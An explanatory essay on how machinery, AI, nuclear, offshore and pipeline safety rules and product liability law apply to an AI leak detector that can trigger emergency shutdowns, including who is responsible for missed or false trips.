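It is less clear whether the special rules for evolving systems apply to a frozen neural network. One reading is that they don't, because a model that stopped learning at the factory no longer evolves. The other is that they do, because the model's behaviour came from training and not from rules an engineer wrote, which is the risk lawmakers had in mind. The first reading fits the wording better, but it would exempt most of the learned detectors likely to be used in safety functions, because engineers prefer to freeze them. A manufacturer would be well advised to ask an assessment body before relying on the first reading.

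A compressor is a machine, so the Machinery Regulation may apply if a supplier sells the AI as a safety component for compressors. A detector in the same building is not necessarily part of the compressor. If the AI protects the building and pipework, the rules for explosive atmospheres or gas supply fit better.

### The cyber agencies' advice

The strongest official statement on AI in plant safety is nonbinding guidance published in December 2025 by CISA and partner agencies in Australia and elsewhere. The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions and advise companies to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop. They also state that humans remain responsible for functional safety.

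The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, have a good business reason for using it in a plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safe arrangements. They want operators to be able to fall back on manual or conventional operation when the AI fails.

An autonomous trip from a small, frozen leak detector does not clearly contradict this guidance. The agencies advise limiting AI control, not forbidding it, and an AI that can only close valves already has limited control. But the pipeline company would have to explain why waiting for a person was more dangerous than acting without one. That is easy for the fast leak, but for the slow leak, with 17 minutes available, the agencies' advice favours human approval or a veto.

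The guidance is more convincing on human responsibility than on keeping a human in the loop. Nobody approves a conventional pressure trip at the moment it acts, but people are still responsible for it because they chose the limit, tested the valve and signed the safety case.

### Nuclear and offshore regulators

Under the draft guidelines, the AI Act's infrastructure category excludes AI that serves as a safety component in nuclear energy production, but it could cover AI in a nuclear station's electrical transmission equipment. Nuclear regulators therefore have most of the responsibility for overseeing AI in nuclear plants.

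The nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States set out shared principles, rather than rules, in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They advised developers to start from existing nuclear safety practice, consider how bad a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has, and design the plant to tolerate the AI's mistakes. An AI that could trip a reactor would therefore need very different evidence from one that sorts maintenance reports. The regulators did not rule out AI in safety roles, but they offered no accepted way to approve it.

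Later official work, such as Adelard's study for the British regulator and the Japanese regulator's report on how operators use AI, has added detail without changing that position much. Neither document gives permission for an AI system to shut down equipment.

The binding rules for nuclear protection are older and don't mention AI. The US design criteria for reactors require protection systems that start automatically, stay separate from the control systems and fail into a safe state. IEEE 603, a standard that US nuclear regulations incorporate, also requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started. The operator must then take a deliberate action to return the equipment to normal. This is nearly the opposite of giving the operator a veto. It reflects a worry that operators might wrongly interrupt a protective action, as they did at Three Mile Island when they cut back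 the emergency cooling.

Norway's Facilities Regulations require offshore installations to have an emergency shutdown system that works independently of other systems and goes to a safe state, or stays in one, if a fault could stop it from working. Control room staff must also be able to bring the installation to a safe state without using the programmable parts of the system. A company could add an AI detector to such an installation, but it could not make the AI the only way to shut down. In Britain, an offshore installation may not operate until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts its safety case. HSE has said that existing health and safety law covers AI, and it expects a risk assessment wherever AI affects safety.

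American law requires every gas compressor station, except small unattended ones, to have an emergency shutdown system that can block the gas and vent the pipework. People must be able to operate this system from at least two places outside the gas area. Most enclosed compressor buildings also need fixed gas detectors that raise an alarm at no more than a quarter of the concentration at which gas can explode. An AI leak detector could be added to this equipment but could not replace it.

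Under the same rules, if a station is the only adequate source of gas for a local distribution system, its emergency shutdown must not act at the wrong time and cause an unintended outage. At such a station, 5.3 false trips a year would be a legal problem as well as an expensive one, so the operator would have good reason to limit the AI to an advisory role until its false alarm rate was far lower.

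### Who answers for a missed or wrong shutdown?

The AI can't be fined or sued, and responsibility falls on the people and companies around it, first of all the pipeline company. Safety law generally puts the duty to control the danger on whoever chooses to run a hazardous plant. Buying a certified detector is evidence of care, but the company keeps the duty and can't pass it to an operator by adding an approval button. The US pipeline regulator fined Enbridge, the company, $3.7 million after the Marshall spill, in which control-room staff had restarted a ruptured line.

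The AI's maker can be liable as well. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The maker can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update under its control.

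The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or property used only for business, so the two kinds of error lead to quite different claims in the EU. Details depend on national law:

| Harm | Claim against the pipeline company | Claim against the AI's maker |
|---|---|---|
| A missed leak injures a worker | Workplace safety and compensation law | Product liability, if the AI was defective |
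| A missed leak destroys a neighbour's house | National liability law | Product liability, if the AI was defective |
| A wrong trip damages the company's own compressor | None; the company or its insurer bears the loss | Mainly the purchase contract |
| A wrong trip cuts off a factory's gas | The supply contract and energy law | Rarely any direct claim |

A maker that worries mainly about lawsuits from injured people has a reason to choose a sensitive alarm limit, because most of the cost of unnecessary shutdowns falls on somebody else. The pipeline company can correct this in the purchase contract by limiting both unnecessary shutdowns and missed ones, and by stating who pays when the AI exceeds those limits. The contract should also specify who keeps the logs, since neither side can prove much without them.

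Regulators can act even when nobody sues. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to property and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The provider must report such a disruption within two days of learning of it. A trip that caused a long regional gas failure might qualify, even if the AI had hurt nobody directly, but an hour-long false trip on a mild day would not. Providers and deployers that breach their main duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

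Individual responsibility is harder to determine. An engineer who hid failed tests, or an operator who knowingly bypassed a working trip, could face personal consequences in many countries. An operator who followed the company's procedure and trusted a wrong output has a much better defence, and an investigator would naturally ask next who wrote the procedure.
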